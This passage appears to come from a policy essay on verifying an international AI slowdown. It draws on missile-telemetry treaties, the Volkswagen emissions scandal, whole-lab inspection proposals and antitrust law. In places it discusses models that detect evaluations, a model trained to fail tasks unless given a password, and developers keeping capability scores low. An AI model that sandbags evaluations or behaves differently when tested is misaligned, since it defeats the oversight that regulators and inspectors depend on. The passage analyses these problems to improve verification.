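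Signed assurances and staff reports work partly by deterring developers from cheating, which makes a flat score better evidence that a developer has slowed.

### Missile telemetry and diesel cars

The US and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to the ground. Each country intercepted the other's telemetry and used it to estimate features that treaties limited, such as the weight a missile could carry. SALT II, a treaty the two countries signed in 1979 but the US never ratified, allowed them to encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. The US later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. Disputes were likely because only the side that encrypted the data knew what was in it.

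START I, signed in 1991, replaced SALT II's exception with a much clearer rule. It banned encrypting telemetry, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over recordings of its flight tests and the information needed to interpret them. An AI agreement could also require the complete records of a developer's internal evaluations, including prompts, budgets and failed runs, instead of a score prepared for outsiders. Developers need accurate internal results to guide their research, so those results should be more trustworthy. A rule that let a developer withhold whatever it considered irrelevant would have the same weakness as SALT II.

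The comparison with missile telemetry fails because each country could detect the other's launches with satellites and radar, so it knew which recordings to expect, whereas nobody outside a company sees an evaluation take place. Radar could also track a missile's flight and provide a check on its telemetry, but an AI model leaves no such independent trace. If a developer had to share every formal evaluation, it might run fewer of them and judge its models informally.

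Volkswagen's diesel cars show how measurements of ordinary use can expose a product that detects when it is being tested. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, published emissions measurements made on the road with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within it, so the equipment was probably not at fault. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in 2015, when US regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 diesel models.

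The work an internal model does for staff is the closest equivalent to a road test of a car's emissions. Inspectors could take a random sample of completed projects and check whether the model had finished tasks of a kind that it failed in the official evaluation. Evaluation awareness would be less of a problem because the model would be doing its normal job. However, only the developer can give access to this work, whereas anybody can rent a car and drive it. The results would also be harder to attribute than a car's emissions, because a research project mixes the work of people and models, and it may be hard to tell how much the model could have done alone. The regulators' threat to withhold approval for sale would not work on a developer that keeps its best model for itself.

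### Inspectors inside the company

Some people think a slowdown agreement should rely mainly on watching what developers do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the US and China would place inspectors in each other's frontier companies. The inspectors could enter the sites, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work records and computing logs, but could not change anything. AI agents would search the records for possible violations.

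According to the proposal, inspections would need no new technology because companies already keep logs of their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop them from starting training runs. These measures don't depend on a model doing its best in a test.

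Inspectors would still use capability measurements for one purpose, to check how much a model's capability and efficiency increased during post-training, the stage after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning. If the increase was too large, they could block the model's deployment or ban the training environments that caused the increase. Safety training could continue as long as it did not raise capabilities much.

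Comparing a model before and after training removes some errors, because a badly calibrated task affects both scores. But it also gives the developer a reason to test the first version thoroughly and the second carelessly, so that the increase looks small. Inspectors could notice this more easily than most testers, since they could compare the two set-ups and read the training data. If a company had trained its model to fail tasks unless given a password, its records would contain the training examples, unless somebody had hidden them.

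Inspectors would learn companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers responds that these secrets already leak through employees who change jobs, published research and espionage, and that neither country could fully protect them from the other. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector would immediately get nearly all of a company's methods, while a spy may get only some of them after months of effort. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public assessment because the evidence could help other developers speed up, and a foreign government's inspectors would see far more than METR's readers did.

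A country could also run a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by auditing the few companies that make advanced chips, comparing the chips sold with those at declared sites, and checking satellite images and electricity use. This should work fairly well for large projects but is less reliable for smaller ones, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If a country refused inspection, the proposal relies on export controls and sabotage instead, which might slow a rival but would not provide evidence that they had worked.

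David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, is less optimistic about doing without new technology. He thinks the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. A slowdown that keeps data centres running to serve customers would therefore be harder for inspectors to verify than a complete shutdown.

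Inspectors can determine what a company has done more easily than how fast its models are improving. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, though it had less access than a whole-lab inspection would provide. Inspection is therefore most useful for agreements that limit inputs or particular activities. An agreement that limits the pace of capability gains would still need scores, and inspectors could make those scores more trustworthy.

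### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together might break competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause has that form because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

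The antitrust risk differs between Alaga and Schuett's four versions of pausing. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because the companies make no agreement, and a legal requirement to pause would largely remove the risk. A direct agreement to pause is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help prove an unlawful agreement.

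Courts might not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might treat catastrophic AI risks more leniently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Alaga and Schuett note that EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

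Sharing scores could cause problems even without a joint pause, because competitors could use an unreleased model's scores to infer what a company may soon be selling. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information and to use an auditor or regulator as an intermediary. The auditor could report only whether each company had stayed within its limit, but rivals would then have no figures to check the auditor's conclusion against.

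Felstead wants US antitrust agencies to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. The agencies have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, though he considers this the least likely in the near term. Such a law would protect companies that stopped, but their obligation to stop would depend on capability tests, so developers would still have a reason to score low.
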